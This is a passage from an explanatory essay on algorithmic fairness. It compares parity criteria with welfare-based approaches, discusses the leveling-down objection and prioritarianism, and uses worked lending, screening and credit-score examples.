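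In Liang and Lu's main example, a doctor must decide whom to treat and knows only which of two equally large groups each patient belongs to. Suppose 90 percent of group 1 needs treatment and 10 percent of group 0 does. A patient's utility is 1 if the decision is correct and 0 if wrong. The welfare designer treats everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, so 90 percent of patients in each group receive the right decision.

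That rule violates equalized odds as badly as possible, because every patient in group 1 who needs treatment gets it and no such patient in group 0 does. The doctor cannot tell patients within a group apart, so satisfying equalized odds requires treating both groups at the same rate. If missing an ill patient is worse than treating a healthy one, a doctor bound by equalized odds will treat everyone. That is the right decision for 90 percent of group 1 but only 10 percent of group 0.

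The table compares the two rules for designers who care about inequality to different degrees. Each figure is the utility level that, if both groups had it, the designer would consider just as good as the actual result.

| Designer's concern for equality | Welfare rule | Treating everyone | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (φ(u) = u) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Moderate (φ(u) = √u) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Only the worse-off group counts | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

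In Liang and Lu's example, the fairness constraint does more harm the more the designer cares about equality between the groups, unless the doctor tosses a coin for each patient. In that case, half the decisions are correct in both groups, and the loss is 0.4 for every designer. Liang and Lu present the relationship as a general feature of the example.

Relaxing the constraint does not resolve the conflict, because the welfare designer treats 100 percent of one group and none of the other. That rule violates any limit below 100 percentage points on the gap in treatment rates.

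Liang and Lu then prove that for every designer who maximizes accuracy under a standard parity criterion, and every welfare designer whose utility function favors different decisions for different types of people, there is some population for which the two choose differently. They can agree about other populations. If 90 percent of both groups needed treatment, treating everyone would maximize welfare and satisfy equalized odds. In the original example, a doctor who knew exactly who was ill could also satisfy both designers.

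Liang and Lu conclude that the veil of ignorance cannot justify parity, but they leave open whether another argument could. They also describe a broader framework in which a designer subtracts a penalty for unfairness from a measure of overall performance. In this framework, a parity constraint imposes an infinite penalty for any violation, while a welfare function imposes a penalty that grows as the groups' utilities move apart.

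### When a constraint helps the disadvantaged group

A regulator who wants to help a disadvantaged group may still find a parity constraint useful, because it is easier to impose on a bank than a social welfare function is. *Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2019) works out when such a constraint helps the group. It treats parity criteria as attempts to equalize welfare under particular assumptions about what people want. Demographic parity equalizes welfare if a loan is worth the same to everyone. Equal opportunity does so if a loan is worth something only to borrowers who will repay, and if the regulator first scales utilities so that each group's highest possible welfare is 1.

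The regulator's assumed utilities may differ from people's actual utilities, and the mismatch can harm the group the regulator means to protect. Suppose a bank gains 1 on a repaid loan and loses 2 on a default, so it lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is above two thirds. Each of two groups has 84 applicants. In group A, 56 have a 75 percent chance of repaying and 28 have a 25 percent chance. In group B, 28 are certain to repay and 56 are certain to default.

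| | Loans in A | Loans in B | Share of future repayers approved in A | Share of future repayers approved in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 56 | 28 | 6/7 | 1 |
| Equal opportunity | 56 | 24 | 6/7 | 6/7 |

If everyone values a loan equally, group B is worse off because it receives half as many loans. But equal opportunity counts only applicants who would repay, and by that measure group A is worse off. The bank could comply by approving the 28 riskier applicants in group A, at a loss of 35, but it would lose only 4 by refusing four applicants in group B who are certain to repay. The constraint therefore leads the bank to take loans away from the group that already had fewer.

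Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that if the assumed and actual utilities agree on which group is disadvantaged, everyone in that group who would have received a loan without the constraint still receives one. Once group A's welfare has fallen to group B's original level, cutting loans further in both groups would only reduce the bank's profit, so the bank has no reason to satisfy the constraint by lending to nobody.

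The theorem guarantees only that the disadvantaged group does not lose, so the group may gain nothing. In the earlier lending example, demographic parity allowed the lender to approve 20 people in each group, which would leave group B no better off than before. The theorem also assumes that, for each type of borrower, a loan is on average worth at least as much as a refusal. This may not hold if defaults damage borrowers' later access to credit.

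These results help to explain Hu and Chen's finding that a fairness constraint can make both groups worse off. This does not happen when a bank can set a separate rule for each group and the constraint exactly equalizes the welfare in question. Hu and Chen's decision-maker instead uses one straight boundary for everyone, under a constraint that only approximates parity.

The regulator doesn't need to know people's utilities precisely. Suppose the utility it assumes for each person is off by at most a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Ben-Porat and colleagues show that the constraint is then safe for the disadvantaged group if one group's assumed welfare is more than 1.5², or 2.25, times the other's. In the earlier lending example, the lender approved 50 people in group A and 20 in group B, a ratio of 2.5, so demographic parity would meet this test.

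### Equal rates with unequal results

Equal approval rates can leave a large gap between groups in what people gain, even when the constraint does not hurt the disadvantaged group. Fadina and Schmidt (2024), in *The Unfairness of ε-Fairness*, give the example of a college that admits 80 percent of applicants from each of two groups. Among admitted students, 90 percent of the standard group and 70 percent of the protected group graduate. They estimate that a degree adds $170,000 to lifetime earnings. The average applicant in the standard group gains $27,200 more than the average applicant in the protected group, although admissions satisfy demographic parity exactly. If students who drop out are also left with $60,000 in loans, the gap grows to $36,800.

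Admitting more applicants from the protected group would not be enough to close the original gap, because the college would have to admit about 103 percent of them to match the standard group's average gain. To close it, the college would have to raise graduation rates or admit fewer people from the standard group. A regulator who looked only at admissions would miss the problem.

Fadina and Schmidt also studied *ε-fairness*, under which a rule passes if the relevant probabilities differ between groups by no more than a small amount ε. They prove that if the groups' probabilities of decisions and outcomes differ at all, one can choose utilities that make the gap in welfare arbitrarily large, but they place no limit on the stakes. When the relevant differences between utilities are at most K, the gap cannot exceed 3εK. If the stakes are $230,000, as in the college example with loans, and each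 probability differs by at most one percentage point, the gap is at most $6,900 per person.

An auditor can use this limit to decide how close to parity is close enough. A gap of one percentage point might be harmless for a store discount but serious for college admission. The limit also requires several probabilities to be close across groups, including the chance that a person is both admitted and successful. In the college example, the admission rates were identical, and the gap came entirely from a probability that demographic parity does not constrain.

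### Screening for diabetes

Parity in lending can benefit applicants at the lender's expense, but in medicine the decision-maker and patients often want the same thing, in which case parity may benefit nobody. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) illustrates this with screening for type 2 diabetes. About one in ten Americans has the disease, which can lead to heart disease, kidney disease and loss of vision. Screening can detect diabetes early, but it costs money and takes time, and some patients lose income by missing work.

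The example relies on medical research suggesting that patients typically benefit from screening if their risk of diabetes is above 1.5 percent. At that threshold, the expected benefit of screening equals its cost, which implies that detecting a case is worth about 67 times the cost of one screening. The researchers trained models to estimate each patient's risk using data from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, a large study of Americans' health.

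Suppose that 80 of the 100 patients in one group and 50 of the 100 in another have a risk above 1.5 percent. A clinic that screens exactly these 130 patients does what is best for every patient given what it knows, but it violates demographic parity. To equalize the screening rates, the clinic could screen 30 more people in the lower-risk group, for whom the expected benefit is smaller than the cost. Or it could turn away 30 people in the higher-risk group who would benefit, or do some of each. Every option makes some patients worse off in expectation and none better off, so the original rule Pareto-dominates them all.

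Equal true positive rates or equal false positive rates would cause the same problem whenever they require a different threshold. The argument assumes that the risk estimates are accurate for both groups and that the clinic can screen everyone who would benefit. If places were scarce, screening one patient would mean refusing another, so changing the rule could help someone.

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022), co-written by Sharad Goel, who also worked on the Broward County study, makes a more general argument about Pareto-dominated decisions. Its example is a college whose admissions officers disagree about how much a diverse class matters but agree on how to rank the applicants within each group. Every Pareto-efficient policy admits the applicants above some threshold in each group. If a fairness criterion leads the college to admit a weaker applicant instead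 of a stronger one from the same group, all the officers would prefer to swap the two, so the decision is Pareto-dominated.

The paper argues that common causal definitions of fairness lead to policies like this. One such definition requires that an applicant would have received the same decision if their race had been different. The objection also applies to the odd rules that predictive parity can require, such as refusing the applicants most likely to repay. It is weaker against demographic parity and equal opportunity, because the best rules under those criteria set a threshold for each group, and an admissions officer who cares enough about diversity might prefer one of them to any alternative.

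### Putting welfare into the decision rule

A decision-maker could keep a concern for equality while ruling out Pareto-dominated decisions. *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) proposes that a planner choose the least unfair of the policies that are Pareto-efficient for the two groups. Suppose a public lender has money for 70 loans and measures each group's welfare by the number of loans it receives. The lender might choose 35 loans for each group over 50 for one and 20 for the other, since neither option is better for both groups. But it would never choose 20 for each, because 35 for each is better for both. The planner does not have to weight the groups in advance, because it uses the measure of unfairness to choose among the efficient policies.

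Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, instead make predictions as accurate as possible while requiring a minimum level of welfare. To measure welfare, they raise each person's benefit to a power between 0 and 1 and average the results, which must be at least τ on average. The power makes an extra unit of benefit count for less when someone already has a lot. For the models they consider, standard optimization methods can find the best solution efficiently.

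They explain the difference from equality with four models that give benefits to five people:

| Model | Benefits | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 for everyone | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 1 for everyone | 1.0 |
| D | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 1.0 |

Someone who cares only about equality prefers A to D, even though four of the five people are better off under D and the fifth loses only 0.02. Heidari and colleagues prefer D to A. When the averages are the same, their measure scores the more equal distribution higher, so it also ranks A above B and C above D. A planner who cared only about the worst-off person would choose A over D.

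Heidari and colleagues tested their method on the COMPAS data. They assigned a benefit of 0 to people with an incorrect unfavorable prediction, 1 to people with a correct prediction, and 1.5 to people with an incorrect favorable one. As they raised the minimum welfare, accuracy fell, and so did the racial gaps in false positive and false negative rates. But a favorable prediction always increases a person's benefit under this scheme, so a high enough minimum leads the model to make favorable predictions about almost everyone. The method accounts for the interests of possible crime victims only through its goal of accuracy.

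A second test, on crime data for American communities, shows that more welfare does not always mean less inequality between groups. The model predicted a number for each community, and the researchers counted higher predictions as more beneficial. As they raised the minimum, the gap between communities with white and nonwhite majorities narrowed at first, then grew again. The model met the higher minimum mainly by adding about the same amount to every prediction, which does not reduce the gap.

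### Alpha fairness and when it justifies parity

The power in Heidari and colleagues' measure determines how strongly it favors people with low benefits. A closely related family of social welfare functions, *alpha fairness*, makes this choice explicit through a number α:

W(u) = Σ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1−α), for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1

W(u) = Σ log uᵢ, for α = 1

Here uᵢ is person i's utility, which must be positive. At α = 0, the function is total utility. As α grows, it gives more weight to people who are badly off, until only the worst-off person matters. The case α = 1, called *proportional fairness*, corresponds to a solution the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining problems in 1950.

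Suppose a college has one place and two applicants. Admission would raise one applicant's utility from 1 to 1.8 and the other's from 3 to 4. Total utility rises more if the second applicant gets the place. Under proportional fairness, admitting the first applicant increases welfare by log 1.8, or 0.59, and admitting the second increases it by log (4/3), or 0.29, so the place goes to the first. With more places, the best policy is to admit the applicants whose admission would increase this welfare the most.

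Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, used alpha fairness to ask when a concern for welfare leads to parity. They assumed that the disadvantaged group has lower utility to begin with and that the benefits of selection are spread evenly over a range within each group. They then compared three situations:

| Example | Benefit to disadvantaged group | Benefit to others | When maximizing welfare gives demographic parity |
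|---|---|---|---|
| Job interviews | 0.2 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | At α = 0.833, if 60% of all people are selected |
| University places for talented but poor students | 0.2 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.8 | At a lower α than for job interviews |
| Mortgages that may end in eviction | −0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | At no α, if 80% of all people are selected |

In the first two situations, fairly small values of α often justified parity. Proportional fairness usually selected a larger share of the disadvantaged group than of everyone else, so a welfare standard may require more than parity. For university places, a low α is enough because some disadvantaged students gain more from admission than anyone else, so even a planner who cares only about total utility has a reason to admit them.

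Mortgages are different because a third of the disadvantaged group would be worse off with one. Approving these applicants is not justified at any value of α, so the group's approval rate never rises above two thirds. If the lender approves 80 percent of all applicants, demographic parity would require it to approve 80 percent of this group too, including some people whom the loan would harm.

Other parity criteria fared worse. Chen and colleagues assumed that qualified people benefit more than unqualified people in the same group, and that selection within each group starts with those who benefit most. If the number of places equals the number of qualified people, equal opportunity holds only when the decision-maker selects exactly the qualified people, so it adds nothing to the requirement of accuracy. If there are fewer places than qualified people, equal opportunity usually requires a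 smaller α than demographic parity does. Predictive parity is a meaningful test only if the decision-maker selects more people than are qualified, because almost everyone selected is qualified when places are scarce.

These conclusions depend on invented ranges of benefits, and Chen and colleagues present alpha fairness as a tool for examining parity criteria, not as the correct theory of justice. Decision-makers can still use the main result to identify the facts that matter: how well off each group already is, how much its members gain from selection, and whether selection hurts any of them.

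### Letting the parties see the options first

A welfare function produces a single best policy, but the people affected may disagree about which function to use. Gupta and colleagues therefore propose showing them the available trade-offs before anyone chooses. They plot every policy's utility to the decision-maker against a measure of how equally it distributes utility among groups of decision subjects. The parties can then compare the policies on the Pareto frontier and negotiate over which to adopt.

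On the German credit data, the policies with the best combinations of accuracy and equal opportunity covered only a small part of this plot. Many of them were also worse than policies found by optimizing the two sides' utilities directly. A lender that considered only accuracy and equal opportunity would therefore miss some of its best options.

Gupta and colleagues also considered policies that use some randomness. For example, a lender could make the chance of approval rise gradually with the score instead of using a strict threshold. To compare sets of policies, they measured how much of the area between the worst and the ideal combinations each set covered. On data from the lender Home Credit, with the same rule for both groups, randomness increased this share from 1 percent to 30 percent when the goal was equal utilities. The share stayed at 85 percent when the goal was to help the worse-off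 group as much as possible.

Randomness therefore helps only in some circumstances. In simulated credit data, it brought no improvement when the lender's loss on a default was at least as large as its gain on a repaid loan, as it is for the lenders in the examples above. Applicants might also object to loans that depend partly on chance, and Gupta and colleagues say institutions would need to explain and justify the practice.

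### Who decides what an outcome is worth

All of these methods require someone to assign utilities to other people, and the result can depend heavily on the values chosen. In the first lending example, raising the number of loans in group B from 20 to 50 leads to about 21 more repaid loans and nine more defaults. If a repaid loan raises the borrower's welfare by 1 and a default lowers it by d, the group's welfare changes by 21 − 9d. It rises by 12 if d is 1 and falls by 6 if d is 3. People who agree on every repayment probability could therefore still disagree about whether the additional loans help group B.

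Researchers make very different assumptions about how much a decision benefits or harms the person it affects. Hu and Chen count any favorable classification as a benefit, even a loan that ends in default. Heidari and colleagues consider an undeserved favorable prediction better for the recipient than a deserved one, while Fadina and Schmidt treat college admission as harmful for students who drop out with debt. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that people may contest the values assigned to these benefits and harms or estimate them badly. They recommend involving the affected people in choosing the values and checking how much the results change under other values. In their tests, the general pattern did not change when they assumed that women benefit more than men from a loan they repay.

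Defenders of the welfare approach can reply that parity also depends on assumptions about welfare. Ben-Porat and colleagues show that demographic parity and equal opportunity are appropriate measures of welfare only under particular assumptions about what a loan is worth. Hu and Chen make a similar point about decisions in general, which is that any set of decisions is what a planner would choose if it gave certain weights to different people's welfare. This applies even to a lender that never writes down a utility function. If the lender has money for one loan and gives it to someone for whom it is worth 1 instead of someone for whom it is worth 4, a planner would do the same only if it gave the first person's welfare at least four times as much weight as the second's.

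This reply shows that value judgments are unavoidable, but not that the designer should make them. Hu and Chen think the welfare approach suits governments best, since they already have to weigh some people's interests against others' when they set taxes or design social programs. A private lender has less authority to do so and has an incentive to choose numbers that make its existing policy look good. An auditor can check for demographic parity using only the lender's decisions and the applicants' groups. To check a claim about welfare, the auditor also needs evidence of what happened to the applicants and a reason to accept the lender's view of what those outcomes were worth to the applicants.

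## The case for parity even at a cost

Even critics of parity have some reason to require it, because it is easier to audit than welfare. Many of its defenders also think a gap between groups can be wrong even when closing it leaves people worse off on average. Some think inequality is bad in itself. Others think an institution wrongs people when its mistakes fall more heavily on their group. Still others see a simple public rule as protection against decision-makers whom nobody can fully trust. These arguments support different fairness criteria, and some are more vulnerable than others to the objection that an institution can achieve parity just by making people worse off.

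### A rule that outsiders can check

A lender that refuses more applicants from one group may say it is sparing them from default. This could be true, or the lender could be protecting its profit, and outsiders will have trouble telling which. *Fairness Accuracy Tradeoff Myth* (2025) cites work by Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg on the *principal-agent problem* between society and the designers of algorithms. This problem arises when one party acts for another but has its own interests and knows things the other can't verify. A parity rule leaves the lender less room to choose assumptions that suit its own interests.

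The philosopher Derek Parfit describes a related argument in *Equality or Priority?* (1991). If officials hand out publicly owned goods that they could easily divide, people who receive less may reasonably suspect favoritism or discrimination. Equal shares remove that suspicion, so officials should divide the goods equally unless they can give the public a reason not to.

Parfit also notes that if officials openly tried to divide the goods equally and failed innocently, the wish to avoid favoritism would give them no reason to correct the result. Similarly, if an investigation found an innocent cause for a gap in approval rates, this argument alone would not require the bank to close the gap.

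The argument also supports some criteria better than others. Demographic parity is easy to check, but checking equal opportunity requires knowing which rejected applicants would have repaid, which nobody observes.

### Equality for its own sake

Parfit uses the term *telic egalitarians* for people who believe that inequality is bad in itself, apart from effects such as envy or domination. To isolate this belief, he imagines two halves of the world that are unaware of each other. In the first state, people in one half have a welfare of 100 and people in the other half have 200. In the second state, everyone has 140. The average is higher in the first state, and the inequality there has no effect on anyone. A person who prefers the second state because of the inequality in the first must think that inequality is bad in itself.

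Most egalitarians also care about total welfare. They would rather have half the population at 199 and half at 200 than everyone at 150. But they might prefer everyone at 150 to half at 101 and half at 200, even though the unequal case has a slightly higher average.

Parfit's *leveling-down objection* applies even to these mixed views. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it by any means must be an improvement in at least one respect. Suppose that half of a population is blind. Blinding the other half would create equality, so a telic egalitarian must accept that it would make the world better in one respect, though it would help nobody. Egalitarians can agree that blinding people would be terrible on balance, but the objection is that nothing about it would be good. Similarly, one can ask whether anything would be good about a hospital making its diagnoses of white patients as inaccurate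 as its diagnoses of Black patients.

Parfit distinguishes strong from moderate egalitarians. Strong egalitarians think inequality can make an outcome worse on balance even when that outcome is worse for nobody. Moderates think the benefits to the better off always outweigh the inequality in such cases. Parfit (2012) later argues that moderates do not escape the objection, because a moral theory can be mistaken about which facts count as well as about the final verdict. In the 1991 lecture, he concludes that the objection has great force but is not decisive.

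Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, argues that the objection gets much of its force from a principle he calls the Slogan: one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone in some respect. As a counterexample, he imagines two afterlives. In the first, saints fare better than murderers. In the second, everyone fares at least as well as in the first, but the murderers fare better than the saints. Most people would find something bad about the second afterlife, even though it is worse for nobody. If they are right, the Slogan is false, and inequality might also be bad without being bad for anyone.

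Temkin accepts that a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world where only some people are. He would still not blind anyone: "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some."

Other philosophers have tried to defend the objection. Marc Ramsay defends the Slogan, arguing that freedom, rights and virtue can be understood in terms of how they affect people, whereas equality of outcome cannot. *Reconsidering the Levelling-down Objection against Egalitarianism* (Doran, 2001) bases the objection on a different principle, so it could hold even if the Slogan is false. Temkin's reply therefore weakens the objection without refuting it. His positive case for equality still rests on the intuition that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own.

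Even if that intuition is correct, it supports parity in algorithmic decisions only indirectly, because it concerns how well off people are rather than how often they receive a given decision.

### Giving priority to the worse off

People convinced by the leveling-down objection can still care about distribution. On what Parfit calls the *priority view*, benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. A prioritarian may therefore prefer a small benefit to someone badly off over a larger benefit to someone well off. An egalitarian might make the same choice to reduce the gap between them, but the prioritarian makes it because of how badly off the person is in absolute terms. Parfit compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. A prioritarian thus sees no improvement when the better off lose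 something and nobody gains.

A prioritarian designer could have an algorithm maximize alpha fairness, with any α above zero. John Rawls's principle is to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, which Parfit interprets as an extreme version of the priority view.

The algorithm would need to estimate how well off each person is and how much a decision would help them. Race or sex would matter only as evidence about these things, so a poor applicant from a generally prosperous group could take priority over a rich applicant from a generally poor one. The designer would also have to decide whether to compare people's present circumstances or their whole lives, since someone with wealthy parents may be short of money this year. Parfit leaves it to judgment how much priority the worse off should get.

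A prioritarian hospital might spend its research budget on a better test for the worse-off group, even if the same money could prevent somewhat more errors in the other group. But it would never make diagnoses worse for one group merely to match another.

Temkin argues that prioritarians also reject the thinking behind the Slogan. Suppose a benefit of the same size could go to either a rich person or a poor one. Most prioritarians think the outcome is better if the poor person gets it, although the total benefit is the same either way. They too judge outcomes by more than the sum of benefits to people, so Temkin thinks they cannot fault egalitarians for doing so.

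### Unequal errors as unequal treatment

Some defenders of parity, whom Parfit calls *deontic egalitarians*, are usually concerned with justice in how people are treated compared with others, and do not claim that inequality makes the world worse. They can avoid the leveling-down objection by holding that there is reason to remove an inequality only when doing so helps the people who are worse off.

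On this view, a Black defendant whom COMPAS wrongly rated as higher-risk still has a legitimate complaint even if the tool minimizes the total number of mistakes. The state chose a procedure that makes mistakes, and people of one race bear more of the risk of being misjudged. Matthias Kuppler and colleagues take a similar position on error rates. They see no obvious reason why some people should deserve or need a higher chance of a prediction error than others.

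This argument concerns mistakes, so it supports predictive equality and equal opportunity more directly than demographic parity. It also requires distinguishing between kinds of mistake, because a hospital could be equally accurate for two groups while missing illness in one and overtreating the other. In an example from the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, a doctor who suspects rabies has to treat the patient even after a negative test, because missing a case would be so much worse than treating someone unnecessarily.

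The main difficulty is that equal treatment has more than one meaning. Applying a single risk threshold to every defendant also treats them equally, but it usually produces different false positive rates across groups. A defender of parity has to explain why equal error rates across groups matter more than equal decisions for people with equal scores. The explanation is more convincing if the scores reflect discrimination, or if the group with more errors already has lower standing in society.

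Relational egalitarians focus on that standing. They hold that equality is mainly about relationships, and that members of a society should be able to live together without some dominating or looking down on others. This lets them distinguish between kinds of leveling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) discusses two American cases that illustrate the difference. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them. The closure left Black and white residents equally without public pools, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1971, but the city had shown that it would rather lose the pools than let Black residents share them. Benton County, Oregon, suspended all marriage licenses after a lawsuit tried to stop it from marrying same-sex couples. Nobody could marry there for a time, but the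 county acted in support of the couples' claim to equal status.

A relational egalitarian can condemn the first decision and defend the second, although both took something from one group without directly giving it to the other. Mittelstadt and his co-authors suggest that developers could similarly lower a model's performance for the advantaged group for a time, so that a company would have no usable product until it improved the model for everyone. But the relational reply does not avoid every form of the leveling-down objection. *Unjust Equal Relations* argues that relational equality may sometimes require what is bad for individuals.

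### How fairness methods level down

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that leveling down is widespread in research on fair algorithms. They use the term broadly, for any loss to a better-off group that is not needed to help a worse-off one, even if the worse-off group also gains. Leveling down happens because a parity criterion constrains only the difference between the two groups' rates. A designer who also wants to preserve accuracy changes the least certain decisions in both groups, which usually means raising one rate and lowering the other.

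They tested two widely used software toolkits on standard examples. In Fairlearn, they applied demographic parity, equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates to the Adult income data. Each time, the worse-off group's rate rose and the better-off group's rate fell. The same happened when they used IBM's AI Fairness 360 on German credit data. These results show only that the methods aren't designed to avoid losses to the better-off group. They are not cases of leveling down in the strict sense, because the worse-off group gained.

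Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a study in which Dominik Zietlow and others found that most fairness methods in computer vision moved closer to equal opportunity by lowering the average true positive rate for every group. In cancer screening, that would mean missing more cancers in every group.

None of this shows how often leveling down occurs across the field. Researchers usually report the gap between groups and the overall accuracy, but readers cannot tell from either figure whether a gap closed because one group gained or because the other lost. Publishing each group's rates before and after the change would make this clear with little extra work.

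### Minimum rates for each group

As an alternative to parity, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose *minimum rate constraints*. These require some rate, such as the approval rate or the true positive rate, to reach at least a level m in every group. For approvals, the condition is

P(D = 1 | G = g) ≥ m, for every group g

Lowering one group's rate never helps satisfy this condition. A decision-maker has a reason to lower a group's rate only if another group needs the places. In the two-group lending example, a minimum of 50 percent would rule out approving only 20 applicants in each group.

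Mittelstadt and colleagues tried the method on the Adult data, where an ordinary model makes favorable predictions about far fewer women than men. As they raised the minimum rate, the women's rate rose until it met the men's, and then both rose together. Reaching parity this way lowered accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity did, because it required changing predictions the model was more confident about. They also tried a lower minimum, equal to the women's rate under ordinary demographic parity. This gave women the same benefit without changing men's predictions, and overall accuracy was higher than under demographic parity, but a gap between women and men remained. The results for the minimum rates come from the training data, so they are more useful for showing how the method works than for predicting its performance on new people.

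A minimum rate is as easy to check as a parity criterion, which weakens the case for parity as the simplest public rule. But it won't satisfy someone who objects to unequal treatment as such, because it allows any gap between groups above the minimum. It also doesn't ensure that decisions benefit people. A lender could reach a minimum approval rate by making loans likely to end in default, so choosing which rate to use and how high to set the minimum still requires a judgment about welfare.

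### The fairness-accuracy frontier

Whether a designer can reduce the gap between two groups' error rates without making anyone worse off depends on the information available. To analyze this, Liang and colleagues plot each algorithm as a point, with group R's error rate on the horizontal axis and group B's on the vertical axis. Points closer to the lower left are more accurate for both groups, and points on the 45-degree line have equal error rates. A point is on the *fairness-accuracy frontier* if no other available algorithm can lower either group's error rate or the gap between them without raising another of these three quantities.

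The shape of the frontier depends on two points, the algorithm that is best for group R and the one that is best for group B.

- *Group-balanced* inputs give each group a lower error rate than the other under its own best algorithm. The two points lie on opposite sides of the 45-degree line, and the frontier runs between them. Along it, one group's errors can fall only if the other's rise.
- *Group-skewed* inputs favor the same group under both algorithms, so both points lie on the same side of the line. The frontier then continues to the point where the gap is smallest. On the way there, both groups' errors can rise while the gap shrinks.

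A lender that knows only how often applicants have moved could have balanced inputs. Suppose frequent moves predict repayment among high-income applicants, who move for better jobs, and default among low-income applicants, who move because of evictions. Each group has 120 applicants, and the pattern holds for 90 of them. If the lender approves only frequent movers, it makes 30 errors in the high-income group and 90 in the low-income group. If it approves everyone else instead, the numbers are reversed. Choosing between the two rules at random gives an expected 60 errors in each group, which helps whichever group would otherwise have had 90. If the lender could also see income, it would make only 30 errors in each group, so hiding group membership would be a mistake whatever the designer's view of fairness.

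A hospital's inputs may be skewed instead. The following case uses error rates from an example by Liang and colleagues. Each group has 120 patients, 60 of whom are ill. A test is right for 90 patients in group R but only 80 in group B.

| Rule | Errors in R | Errors in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the test for everyone | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Follow it for half of each group, toss a coin for the rest | 45 | 50 | 5 |
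| Toss a coin for everyone | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Follow it for all of B and two thirds of R, toss a coin for the rest | 40 | 40 | 0 |

If the hospital doesn't know which group a patient belongs to, it can close the gap only by ignoring the test, which raises errors in both groups. If it does know, it can limit errors to 40 in each group, but this still makes group R worse off without helping group B.

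A designer who cares only about total errors would follow the test. To see when a concern for equality changes this, let R and B be the numbers of errors in the two groups, with B at least as large as R. Suppose the designer minimizes the average plus a penalty w for each unit of the gap:

(R + B)/2 + w(B − R) = (1/2 − w)R + (1/2 + w)B

If w is 1/4, the designer would accept up to three more errors in group R to prevent one in group B, as a prioritarian might, but would still follow the test here. Once w exceeds 1/2, the weight on group R's errors becomes negative, so the designer prefers more of them as long as group R remains better off. This designer is a strong egalitarian in Parfit's sense and would choose 40 errors in each group. Only a w above 5/2 would justify ignoring the test for everyone.

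Liang and colleagues call such a loss of accuracy for both groups "justified" if some designer who values both accuracy and fairness could choose it, without implying that everyone should. They suggest that colleges that stop using admissions tests may be making this kind of choice, since the scores predict grades for all the relevant groups, but better for some.

### Disagreements about values and about facts

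A strong egalitarian and a prioritarian would agree on the facts in the hospital's table but choose different rows, because they disagree about whether a gap matters when closing it helps nobody. More data would not change that. Ordinary people disagree too. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment by Fisman and others in which 31 percent of subjects chose more equal payoffs that left everyone with less. The dispute over whether equal treatment means equal thresholds or equal error rates is also largely about values.

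But most egalitarians also care about welfare, and much of their disagreement with the welfare view is about facts. If unequal error rates damage people's self-respect or their trust in the courts, a full welfare calculation should include that harm, and researchers can try to measure it. Researchers can also test a lender's estimates of its borrowers' welfare against how the borrowers later fare. If the estimates are reliable, the lender has less need to replace them with a simple rule.

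Evidence can also show whether leveling down is the only way to close a gap. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) develops statistical methods for estimating the frontier from data, which could help an auditor judge whether a hospital's inputs are skewed. The hospital could then look for better information about the group it understands less well. If a second test cut group B's errors from 40 to 30, egalitarians, prioritarians and people who care only about total errors would all want the hospital to use it.

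## Whether more favorable decisions leave people better off later

A borrower who defaults may end up worse off than someone the lender refused, so a fairness requirement that increases approvals can harm the group it is supposed to help. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* models how credit scores change after one round of lending. It proves that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise a disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it.

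### How one round of lending changes credit scores

In their simulations, Liu and colleagues assume that a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default. If the borrower repays with probability ρ, the expected change is

Δ = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

A loan therefore raises the borrower's expected score if ρ is above 2/3. The lender in the earlier examples breaks even only at 0.8.

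| Repayment probability | Lender's expected profit | Borrower's expected score change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.5 | +52.5 |
| 0.7 | −0.5 | +7.5 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | −37.5 |

Between 2/3 and 0.8, more lending helps borrowers at the lender's expense. Below 2/3, it harms both.

To find the effect on a whole group, let π(x) be the share of its members with score x, τ(x) the probability that the lender approves them, and Δ(x) their expected score change if it does. The group's average score then changes by

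Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

People whom the lender refuses count as unchanged. A rejected application can lower a score in reality, but much less than a default does.

The *outcome curve* plots Δμ against the share of the group that the lender approves. The lender approves the safest applicants first, so each additional loan does less good than the one before, and the curve rises to a peak and then falls. Suppose group B has 20 applicants with a repayment probability of 0.9, 30 at 0.7 and 50 at 0.5.

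| Loans in group B | Change in average score | Lender's profit from group B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (most profitable) | +10.5 | 10 |
| 50 (best for average score) | +12.75 | −5 |
| 56 | +10.5 | −14 |
| 84 | 0 | −56 |
| 100 | −6 | −80 |

If a requirement raises the number of loans from the profit-maximizing 20 to any number below 56, the group's average score rises by more than it would have at 20. Between 56 and 84 loans, the average still rises, but by less than it would have at 20, which Liu and colleagues call *relative harm*. At 84 loans the average does not change, and above 84 it falls, which they call *active harm*.

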